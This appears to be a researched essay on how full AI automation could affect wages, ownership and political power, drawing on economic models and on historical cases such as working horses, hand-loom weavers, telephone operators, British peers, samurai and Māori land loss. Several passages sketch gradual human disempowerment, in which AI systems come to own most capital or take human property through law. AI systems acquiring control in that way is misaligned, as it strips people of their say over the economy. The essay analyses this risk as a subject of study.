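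Automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages first rise and then fall. Labour stays scarcer than capital only while K/L, the amount of capital per unit of labour, is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, labour stops being scarcer when machines can do about 91% of tasks. In one example, wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of tasks and then fall by about 85%, while there are still tasks that no machine can do.

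In this model, for a given technology, wages are the same with full automation as with none, and higher in between. Today's economy is partly automated, so wages could collapse from their current level even if Restrepo's guarantee holds.

New capital can push wages back up by making labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

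| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

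If some tasks always remain for people, then with the paper's parameter values, wages grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. In a later overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek stresses that wages may fall just because automation is too fast, even if AI never learns to do everything.

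The same parameter values imply that a collapse would cut wages from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. This would ruin many households, but an average worker in a rich country could still buy food with the remaining third. The size of the drop depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour, so it is not a forecast. These scenarios also hold general technology constant. In an extension of the model where AI speeds up research, wages benefit too.

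### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

Wages are more likely to fall too low to live on if production requires something that nobody can make more of. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz start with a simple case, in which output depends on capital and on the sum of human and machine labour. Adding machine labour at first lowers human wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. Higher returns then attract investment. Once capital has grown in proportion to total labour, wages return to their original level, although workers' share of income approaches zero.

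The result changes when the model includes land or another natural resource in fixed supply. A growing machine workforce raises the resource's price, real wages fall, and the owners of the resource collect the gains. Workers can lose even if production doesn't need much land, because they need land to live on and richer people can outbid them for it.

Barnett uses a formula in which output equals A × L^a × K^b × T^c, where A is technology, L is labour (including AI), K is capital, T is land, and the three exponents add up to one. Suppose, for example, that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by about 21%. If both grow a millionfold, wages fall by about 75%, and technology has to become about four times as productive to offset the fall. Technological progress could therefore keep wages up if production needs only a modest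 amount of land. Wages would fall more steeply if land were harder to replace than this formula assumes.

Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages up for a while, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Even at 1% growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. When progress slows, adding more AI workers will lower wages. In a world with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people die and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers remove this floor, since they may need far less energy than a person to do the same work. Land that could grow food might then earn more as a site for computers.

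He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though he acknowledges that these are guesses. The argument about physical limits shows that progress must slow at some point in the next 30,000 years, which doesn't help much in predicting the next hundred. For the near term, he argues that AI workers might multiply faster than the equipment they need, because compute doubles every few years while railways and factories take much longer to build.

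Restrepo accepts that his guarantee would fail if land or energy were scarce, because people who produced things the old way would have to compete with the AI economy for these resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. But when Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource such as minerals a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. That simulation leaves out improvements in general technology, which Restrepo and Barnett rely on to offset the shortage.

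People would not necessarily go hungry if wages fell below subsistence. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for a company that aims to automate all work, predicts that wages will collapse but most people will become much better off, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. People without savings would depend on the state or on charity.

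## What happened to workers and working animals that machines replaced?

Nobody can yet test a model of an economy in which AI does every job, but machines have already replaced a few groups of workers almost completely. Good records exist for working horses, the hand-loom weavers of the British cotton industry and American telephone operators. Most of the horses were never given other work, and the weavers lost most of their income within a generation. Many operators ended up in worse jobs or none, but the young women who would have become operators after them found other work.

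### Working horses

Early industrialisation increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still moved people and goods to and from the stations, and growing cities needed them for cabs, omnibuses and deliveries. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

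Cars and tractors then reversed the trend. By 1960 the number of horses had fallen nearly 88% to three million, which implies a peak of about 25 million some years after 1900. Longreads (2015) gives a slightly faster decline, of nearly 50% by the 1930s and 90% by the 1950s. In England the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and had fallen below two million by 1924.

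The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) remarks that making horses cheaper to keep by cutting their oat rations might have delayed the tractor but wouldn't have stopped it. Racing and leisure riding needed only a small fraction of the horses, and owners could breed fewer.

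The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and human workers famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to show how productivity statistics can mislead. A farm that harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with 100 horses might later harvest the same amount with tractors and 10 horses. Output per horse would rise from 10 tonnes to 100, although the horses would be doing less of the work and would soon be gone. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that workers' jobs are secure.

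*Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) recounts that by 1982 Leontief thought computers would break with past experience because they take over mental work. He argued, in a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses had. Most economists rejected the analogy with horses.

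### Hand-loom weavers

To make cotton cloth, spinners turn raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines sped up spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in 1780 and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, families could do it at home, and many former spinners took it up. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

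The weavers' pay had started to fall long before their numbers did. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they reportedly earned up to 40 shillings for a four-day week. Average weekly earnings were down to 20 shillings in 1806, a little over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. By then, many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a week's income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

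Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom, a weaving machine for factories, for the fall in hand-loom weavers' earnings between 1806 and 1820, but their figures suggest that it can't explain the whole fall. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and the early ones worked hardly faster than a person. Yet the average wages they give for the whole cotton industry imply that hand-loom earnings had already dropped to about 14 shillings by 1815, which is roughly half of the total fall. Newcomers crowding into an easy trade and wartime disruption of exports probably account for much of this early decline. The power loom then prevented a recovery. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

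Few weavers could find better work. Cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820, mostly in spinning, and no other industry near the weavers was booming. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and they agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbouring employer. Some weavers chose to stay at home in poverty because they hated factory discipline.

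The weavers also had little political power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain collectively. Weavers petitioned Parliament repeatedly, but a bill to give them a minimum wage failed in 1808. Frustration with Parliament fed demands for wider voting rights. In the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, the authorities violently broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Later official inquiries, including the one in 1835, documented the weavers' poverty but did not end it.

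The trade took another generation to disappear. There were 240,000 hand-loom weavers in 1831, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. Over those 31 years, cotton factories added 265,000 jobs, slightly more than hand-loom weaving lost. These totals don't show who took the new jobs, but factories hired mainly young people and women, so the weavers' children probably had a much better chance of getting one than the weavers did. Even the children had to wait for better pay, because real wages in cotton factories hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. Someone who started weaving at 15 in 1800 would have been 65 before factory pay improved.

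Average real wages across the country rose between 1815 and 1851, by 25% using the price index of the economic historian Robert Allen, which Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, and by 51% using Clark's. The two indexes differ largely in the price of bread. The weavers' real earnings collapsed under either index.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a cable into a switchboard. In 1920 this was among the most common jobs for young American women. It employed about 4% of young, white, US-born working women. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps 15% of some birth cohorts did the job at some point. The telephone company AT&T then began to install mechanical switches, which let customers dial for themselves.

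AT&T replaced telephone operators with dialling one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to study how the change affected young women's employment. They dated the switches across the country from company archives and 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used the census to compare how young women's employment changed in cities that switched and in cities that had not yet done so. Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

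The researchers used family trees that genealogists had built online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to another ten years later, including women who had married and changed their names. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not automated and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

The switch took minutes and cut the number of young operators in a city by 50% to 80%. Women who were already operators did worse than operators elsewhere. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 at the time of the switch were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. The women still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that after a year, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and 27 had done neither.

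Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as before. For every 1,000 young women at work, there were about 15 fewer telephone operators, but 5 more typists and secretaries and 8 more restaurant workers. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest, for example, that doctors may have wanted stenographers earlier but couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff.

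It is less certain that other jobs made up for the lost operator jobs than that the existing operators lost out. The lost jobs amounted to only 0.66 percentage points of the employment rate, which has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the employment rate alone can't quite prove that other jobs replaced them. The growth in typing and restaurant work makes it much more plausible. Wages in the alternative jobs did not visibly fall, though the data can't rule out a change of 10%. The youngest women moved into slightly worse-paid work, and young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

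Nationally, automation was slow. Inventors had built the first mechanical switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not finish replacing its manual exchanges until 1978. In a separate paper, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to redesign much of its business before automating. The number of operators rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the telephone network was expanding, even as nearly a third of AT&T's telephones were moving to dial.

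American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, but the voting age was 21, and many operators were younger. Company unions replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s. AT&T needed regulators' approval for each switch, and it often got permission to raise its prices at the same time.

### Is past automation a fair comparison?

| | Horses | Hand-loom weavers | Telephone operators |
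|---|---|---|---|
| Did demand rise first? | Yes, for at least 60 years | Yes, while spinning was mechanising | Yes, until about 1930 |
| How long did the decline take? | About 50 years | About 30 years for pay, then another 30 for numbers | Minutes in each city, nearly 60 years nationally |
| Was there other work? | Almost none | Little at first, more for the next generation | Yes, but often worse for existing operators |
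| Did they have votes or property? | Neither | Few votes, and looms that lost their value | Votes from age 21, probably little property |

Growing employment did not protect any of these three groups. It does not predict a collapse either, since many occupations have grown alongside machines without disappearing, and these cases are famous because they ended badly. But the number of workers can start to fall long after their conditions worsen. The number of weavers held steady for a decade after their pay had collapsed, because they accepted lower pay rather than leave the trade.

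History is a reasonable guide to a period when AI can do some jobs but not others. People already in an automated trade would probably bear most of the losses, especially if they are older or the economy is weak. The weavers' experience suggests that pay could also fall in jobs AI can't yet do. If AI took over several occupations at once, the people leaving them could crowd into whatever work was easiest to learn and push down pay there.

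The comparison no longer holds if AI can do every kind of work. The next generation of women recovered because employers wanted typists and waitresses, and no machine could do those jobs. New kinds of work might still appear in a fully automated economy, but AI could do those too, such as taking notes for a doctor. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had changed his mind and wrote in a letter that machines able to do all work would leave no demand for labour. Economic models suggest he was slightly too pessimistic, since people could still sell their work for what the AI equivalent would cost.

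On this point, people facing full automation would be more like horses than telephone operators, because engines took over pulling and carrying, which was nearly all that horses had to offer. Unlike horses, though, people could still find work with customers who want a human to serve them, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the strongest reason to expect human work to survive. The 88% fall was also in the number of horses rather than the number of jobs. Owners had bred that many horses for work, whereas people would still be there after employers stopped needing them, and would need another source of income.

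That income could come from property. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies that replace them. The history of cotton shows that the kind of property matters a great deal. Many weavers owned their looms, but this helped them little once power looms were cheaper to run. As early as 1780, spinners had complained to Parliament that the poor owned the small spinning machines while the rich owned the big patented ones. By the same logic, owning an office or a professional licence would protect people much less than owning part of the AI.

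People can also vote. Leontief joked that if horses had been able to vote, they might have got the money they needed from Congress. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Alaska, where people voted two to one to create a fund from the state's oil revenue. In 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that if voting fails, people can revolt, which horses could not do. But a government with loyal soldiers can break up a protest, as happened at Peterloo.

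Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the better wages after about 1850 partly to wider voting rights and legal trade unions, and partly to railways and heavy industry, which created new tasks that only people could do. British workers gained political power while employers badly needed them, so their success doesn't show that votes would be enough on their own. None of the three cases involves people who had votes and property but could not earn a living wage.

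## Can people keep their power through what they own?

People who can't earn a living wage could still live on dividends, rent and interest, as many pensioners and landlords do now. They could also vote their shares to help steer the companies that replaced them. If everyone did this, humanity would become a class of owners living off the work of AI. But this would work only if ordinary people owned a good part of the economy at the start and didn't lose it later through economic growth or changes in the law.

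### How fortunes drift apart

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality compound from one generation to the next. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because while machines needed workers, extra capital raised wages and lowered its own return. Once machines can fully substitute for labour, this limit on inequality would disappear.

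Income and wealth are already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same types of assets in the same proportions, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

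But people don't own the same mix of assets. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. These poorer households hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building or running AI.

Fortunes could diverge even from an equal start. Suppose two families each have $1 million and no wages. The first earns 10% a year and reinvests four fifths of it, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. The second earns 8%, because it can't get into the best investments, and reinvests half, so its fortune grows by 4%.

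| Year | First family | Second family | Second family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 50 | $47 million | $7.1 million | 13% |
| 100 | $2.2 billion | $50.5 million | 2% |

For the first 18 years, the second family spends more than the first. After a century it can spend about $2 million a year, 50 times as much as at the start, but it has almost no influence over what the economy builds compared with the first family. Even if the second family also earned 10%, its share after a century would be just under 6% because it reinvests only half.

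Returns would probably differ, though, because good investment advice has fixed costs that are worth paying only for a large fortune, and many young companies take money only from large investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might narrow the gap in returns, for example by pooling small savings, but they doubt AI would close it.

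The forces that break up fortunes today would also weaken. New entrepreneurs now overtake old fortunes, but in a fully automated economy the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that investors own. Heirs might still squander what they inherit, but their families could never earn it back. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up with rich ones. They have done so by importing machines for underused workers to operate, which wouldn't help if machines didn't need workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

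### Could people as a whole lose their share?

This scenario is a case of power concentration, because people still own everything but only a few own much. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that even the rich would lose their position if growth were fast enough.

People may not keep their power through what they own, because fast growth creates new kinds of capital. Owners of farmland before the Industrial Revolution did not automatically own the later railways and steel mills, and owners of today's companies might not own whatever becomes valuable after AI. Spreading money across the economy through an index fund may not solve this, because index funds buy established companies and most of the growth may happen in new ones that outsiders can't easily invest in. Investors also can't predict which ventures will succeed,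 so they can't set terms that capture all of the gains.

Any gains that existing owners fail to capture go to newcomers, who in this case could be AI systems. Beren points out that even if only 1% of the gains leaks away in each round of growth, the original owners' share keeps shrinking towards zero. This is true, but the speed depends greatly on the size of the leak. Suppose an economy doubles ten times, which makes it about 1,000 times larger, and that the owners reinvest everything:

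| Part of the growth on their capital that owners lose | Their share after ten doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

If only 1% of new value leaked to people other than the established owners, it would hardly matter for a very long time, but a leak of 50% would end the owners' dominance within a few doublings of the economy. Beren thinks established owners probably captured less than half of new value during the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is probably true today, but he gives no data for this. He also expects most people to live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy falls.

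In the past, the newcomers were other people. AI systems could take their place only if they kept some of what they earned, and the law currently doesn't allow an AI system to own anything. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong made a related objection. If AI were reliably loyal to its owners, they would be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers all devoted themselves to making the aristocrats richer, so the owners would lose very little of their wealth to others.

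Kulveit agrees with Beren in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems to have better information than humans and the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the same essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds a dilemma. If the law lets AI systems own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it. If it doesn't, they will find it hard to do business. The second half seems weaker, because an AI system could trade on behalf of a human owner, as a purchasing manager does for a company.

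Even with loyal AI, most shareholders would have little influence. An investor with an index fund owns a tiny part of many companies and has little reason to study any one of them, whereas managers study their own company full time. Beren expects this gap to widen when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow, so people could lose practical control long before they lose ownership. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes a similar distinction between receiving income from capital and controlling it. Someone who lives on a government payment can influence companies only by voting for politicians, while a shareholder can also vote on how a company is run and still receives dividends if it moves abroad.

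### Would the law still protect human owners?

A share certificate is worth something only if courts enforce it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it implausible that AI could become capable of everything yet remain under human control and under property law as understood in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If people kept control and goods became abundant, he expects that ideas about property would change considerably. He also asks why anyone should mind not owning the robots if they already have every material thing they want. That is a fair question about living standards, but people who own nothing would still have little say in what the robots build.

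Zvi agrees that the security of property is a large unstated assumption, and finds it especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth. Philosophers usually reply that property is too useful to abandon. Guive Assadi defends a version of this reply in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), arguing that property rights have been extremely useful for coordination throughout history, so very capable AI systems would want some system of property too.

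A system of property rights might not protect people, because AI systems could respect one another's property and still take what humans own. Zvi claims that groups with a lot of wealth but little other power have often lost their property in this way. In several historical cases, owners lost their position under a functioning legal system, and their losses differed greatly.

### The British aristocracy

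Landed aristocrats are Beren's main historical example. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. In Britain this happened without a revolution or foreign conquest.

From the 1870s, cheap imported grain and meat pushed down British farm prices. Some landowners' farm incomes fell by as much as half, and by the early 20th century farmland had lost almost two thirds of its value. Inheritance taxes also rose. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced a new estate duty with a top rate of 8%, which had risen to 20% by 1910 and 40% by 1920.

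The aristocracy held political power mainly through the House of Lords, where hereditary peers could veto laws. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that extended inheritance duties on landed estates, according to History of Parliament's *The role and power of the Victorian House of Lords* (2025). After two general elections, the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. The Lords gave in by 131 votes to 114. They lost the power to reject money bills and could only delay most other laws, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*.

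Large land sales followed the First World War. A trade paper estimated in 1921 that a quarter of the land in England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a conference paper on these sales, puts that quarter at six to eight million acres but treats the estimate with caution. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the Lords (*House of Lords Act 1999*), and the last of them left in April 2026 (Macartney 2026, *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*).

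Britain's hereditary peers kept their money much longer than their power. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton studied the probate records of about 3,000 peers, which list the value of what each left at death. The peers' wealth showed no link to the price of farmland. It began to decline only after the First World War, roughly in line with the wealth of other rich people, whose share of the national total was shrinking. Throughout the period, the median peer died a millionaire in today's money.

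*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses similar records but dates the serious decline from the Second World War. It finds that the old landed families declined earlier, but the wealth of businessmen who had recently become peers hid this in the overall figures. Adjusted for inflation, peers' fortunes have since recovered to Victorian levels, though not relative to the rest of the country. Both studies' figures leave out wealth in trusts and much of the land that families had tied up for their heirs.

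The peers lost their veto in 1911, about a decade before their personal fortunes began to shrink. Industry had already overtaken farming, so landowners as a group had lost economic weight. Individual peers were still very rich, but their wealth did not stop voters and their representatives from taking the veto away by law. This order of events fits poorly with Beren's expectation that people's political power will outlast their economic power.

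Some LessWrong commenters saw the aristocracy as a success story because the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Britain had a few hundred peers, but nobles made up 7–8% of Spain's population in 1768, and most of their descendants don't live on rents today. Many noble families elsewhere also lost their land through revolution or land reform. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* acknowledges in a footnote that many descendants of aristocrats probably live better than they would have without industrialisation.

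### The samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warrior class and, with their families, were about one in twenty of the population. Most owned no land and lived on stipends from their lords, usually measured in rice. After a short civil war in 1868–69, a new national government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends, which made up around a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

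In 1876 the government converted the stipends into bonds. The smallest stipends became bonds worth up to 14 years' income at 7% interest, so the interest almost matched the old payment (14 × 7% = 98%). The largest became bonds worth five years' income at 5%, which cut the yearly payment by three quarters. A great lord could live very well on the remaining quarter. But earlier reforms had already reduced many stipends, and ordinary samurai often received less interest than a labourer earned. By 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled, while the interest stayed the same. Many samurai sold their bonds or lost the money in businesses they didn't know how to run.

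The government also banned most samurai from wearing swords in 1876, and several revolts broke out that autumn. The largest revolt of the period, the Satsuma Rebellion, began early in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the government to power. The new conscript army, mostly commoners, defeated the rebels in about eight months. So the samurai's decline did involve fighting, although the government had ended their stipends by decree and needed the army only afterwards.

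A stipend gave the samurai an income but no control over its source, and Trammell and Ho identify the same weakness in government payments. The bonds were more secure, because samurai could sell them or use them to found a bank, but their value still depended on a government that could print money. Trammell and Ho also warn against fatalism, because rich countries today make large payments to old and disabled people whose labour they hardly need. However, these people can vote, while the samurai had no parliament to elect until 1890.

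Many individual samurai still did well. They were better educated than most Japanese, and the leaders of the new government came from their class. Former samurai held many senior posts for decades, and others became teachers or police officers. People in a fully automated economy would have few such jobs.

### Land lost through allotment and the courts

Native American tribes mostly held their reservations in common, so no individual could sell a piece of one. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the US government to divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The government declared much of the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlers, often at a low price.

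The government was supposed to hold each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and did not owe property tax. From 1906, officials could end the trust early for owners they judged competent, sometimes without the owner's consent. The owner then had full title, so the land could be taxed, mortgaged and sold. Many owners had little cash, and they lost their land when they couldn't pay the tax or repay a loan, or sold it to cover other debts. When an owner died, the heirs often inherited shares too small to farm, and officials leased or sold the land for them.

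Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, according to figures that Commissioner of Indian Affairs John Collier gave Congress when it was about to end allotment. Around 60 million acres, or about two thirds of the loss, was surplus tribal land lost through government decisions rather than through sales by people who had received a plot. Some 27 million acres had belonged to individual owners.

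Private sales played a larger part in New Zealand, where Māori communities also held land collectively. An 1865 law had the Native Land Court turn their customary rights into titles that the owners could sell. A single claimant could bring a piece of land before the court, and relatives who stayed away risked losing their rights to it. The court usually named no more than ten owners. Their community often regarded them as trustees, but the law allowed them to sell without asking anyone else. After 1873 the court had to list every owner, which let buyers acquire shares one by one and then ask the court to separate out their part.

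The process pushed families into debt. Claimants had to pay for a survey and for court fees, and they might spend weeks in a distant town, buying food and lodging on credit. Shopkeepers and land agents lent readily because they expected repayment in land. A family could therefore win its case and still lose the land. Māori owned about 80% of the North Island in 1860, 40% in 1890 and 9% in 1939. The court caused only part of this loss, since the government also confiscated around three million acres in the 1860s, some of which it later returned.

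### How peaceful were these losses?

Most individual transfers of allotted or Māori land involved signatures, tax bills or court orders, without soldiers. But in both countries armed force had come first, and it remained possible. Many tribes lived on reservations because the US Army had defeated or removed them. Three years after the Dawes Act, soldiers killed more than 200 Lakota at Wounded Knee. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent, even if a treaty required that consent. In New Zealand, the Native Land Court began its work while colonial forces were still fighting Māori in the North Island.

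The people who lost land also had little influence over the laws. Most Māori men could vote from 1867, but they had only four seats in a parliament of more than 70 members. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924. The settlers' own property, however, was well protected. Zvi fears that AI systems might repeat this pattern.

The danger may be smaller than in these cases for people who have not lost a war and who start out writing the laws. But the cases are evidence that strong property rights don't protect every owner. A legal system can enforce contracts strictly and still transfer most of a group's property to others, if the group can't change the rules on debt, taxes and sales.

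### Losing rank and losing a livelihood

British peers lost their rank but mostly stayed rich. Many lower-ranking samurai lost both their rank and their income, and many Native Americans and Māori lost their main source of food and money when they lost their land. The peers had much more to begin with, and those who sold land could put the money into shares.

Most people today have far less wealth to fall back on than a Victorian duke did, and richer owners could outbid them for land. In the example of the two families, the second family becomes 50 times richer over a century. But if the price of land rises by 8% a year, as fast as the first family's fortune, land ends up about 2,200 times as expensive. The second family's fortune would then buy about one forty-fourth as much land as it could at the start.

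## Do governments serve people whose work and taxes they do not need?

Shareholders depend on governments to enforce their property rights, and people who live on public benefits depend on governments to pay them. Several historians and political scientists think that people gained many of their rights because rulers needed their money, work and military service. If so, a government that could get its money and security from AI would have less reason to respect those rights.

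### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of this argument in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers spent much of their money on war. They could take some of what they needed by force, but people hid their grain, evaded taxes and rebelled, so it was often easier to bargain. Rulers called assemblies to approve taxes and gave towns legal protections in return for loans. After the French Revolution, states drafted ordinary men in large numbers, and the bargaining spread to the rest of the population. Tilly also wrote that many new states didn't have to bargain during the Cold War because they got weapons and military aid from abroad. Their armies grew strong without their governments conceding much to civilians.

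The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the fear of revolution. In their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the poor can threaten a revolt only at certain moments. The rich could promise them public spending, but the poor know that the rich may withdraw it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then defend the spending even when they can't threaten a revolt. Lord Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. On this account, a government whose police could put down any revolt would not have needed to extend the vote.

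Military service also affected who paid taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that wider voting rights did little by themselves to raise taxes on the rich. Governments raised these taxes steeply when they drafted mass armies for the world wars. The top rate of American income tax went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Many people thought that if poor men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay for the war. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that this argument will return, because modern armies need far fewer soldiers.

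People whose labour is needed don't always get rights, though, because labour gives them power only if they can refuse to work and are hard to replace. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and kept them working by force. Today foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait, but they can't vote there, and their employers can usually replace anyone who complains.

The history of schooling also fits the bargain less well than it might seem. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan when they describe universal education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, but Paglayan herself argues that rulers mostly wanted obedience. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries, she found that democratisation had little effect on primary school enrolment on average. In three quarters of the countries, most of the population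 already had access to primary school before democracy arrived. In a 2022 paper, she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, which had made elites afraid of the population. Chile did so after its civil war of 1859.

These rulers did depend on their people in one sense, because they needed them not to revolt, but they gave up nothing in return. A government with automated police might no longer need schools to prevent revolt, or it might keep using them to teach loyalty.

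### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that governments and companies invest in people largely because it pays. Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $120,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $150,000 and gains $30,000. If AI pushes wages down so far that schooling adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $90,000. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less financial reason to pay for them.

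Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. The resource curse is the tendency of many countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and govern worse than similar countries without them. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its government revenue from oil. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on company profits brought in 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. The worry is that AI companies could one day pay for government as oil does in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI could also replace soldiers and officials, and because it won't run out. An oil state has some reason to train workers, since it will need them when its oil runs out.

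Oil income has not always led to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, which gave him good reason to spend money on winning people over.

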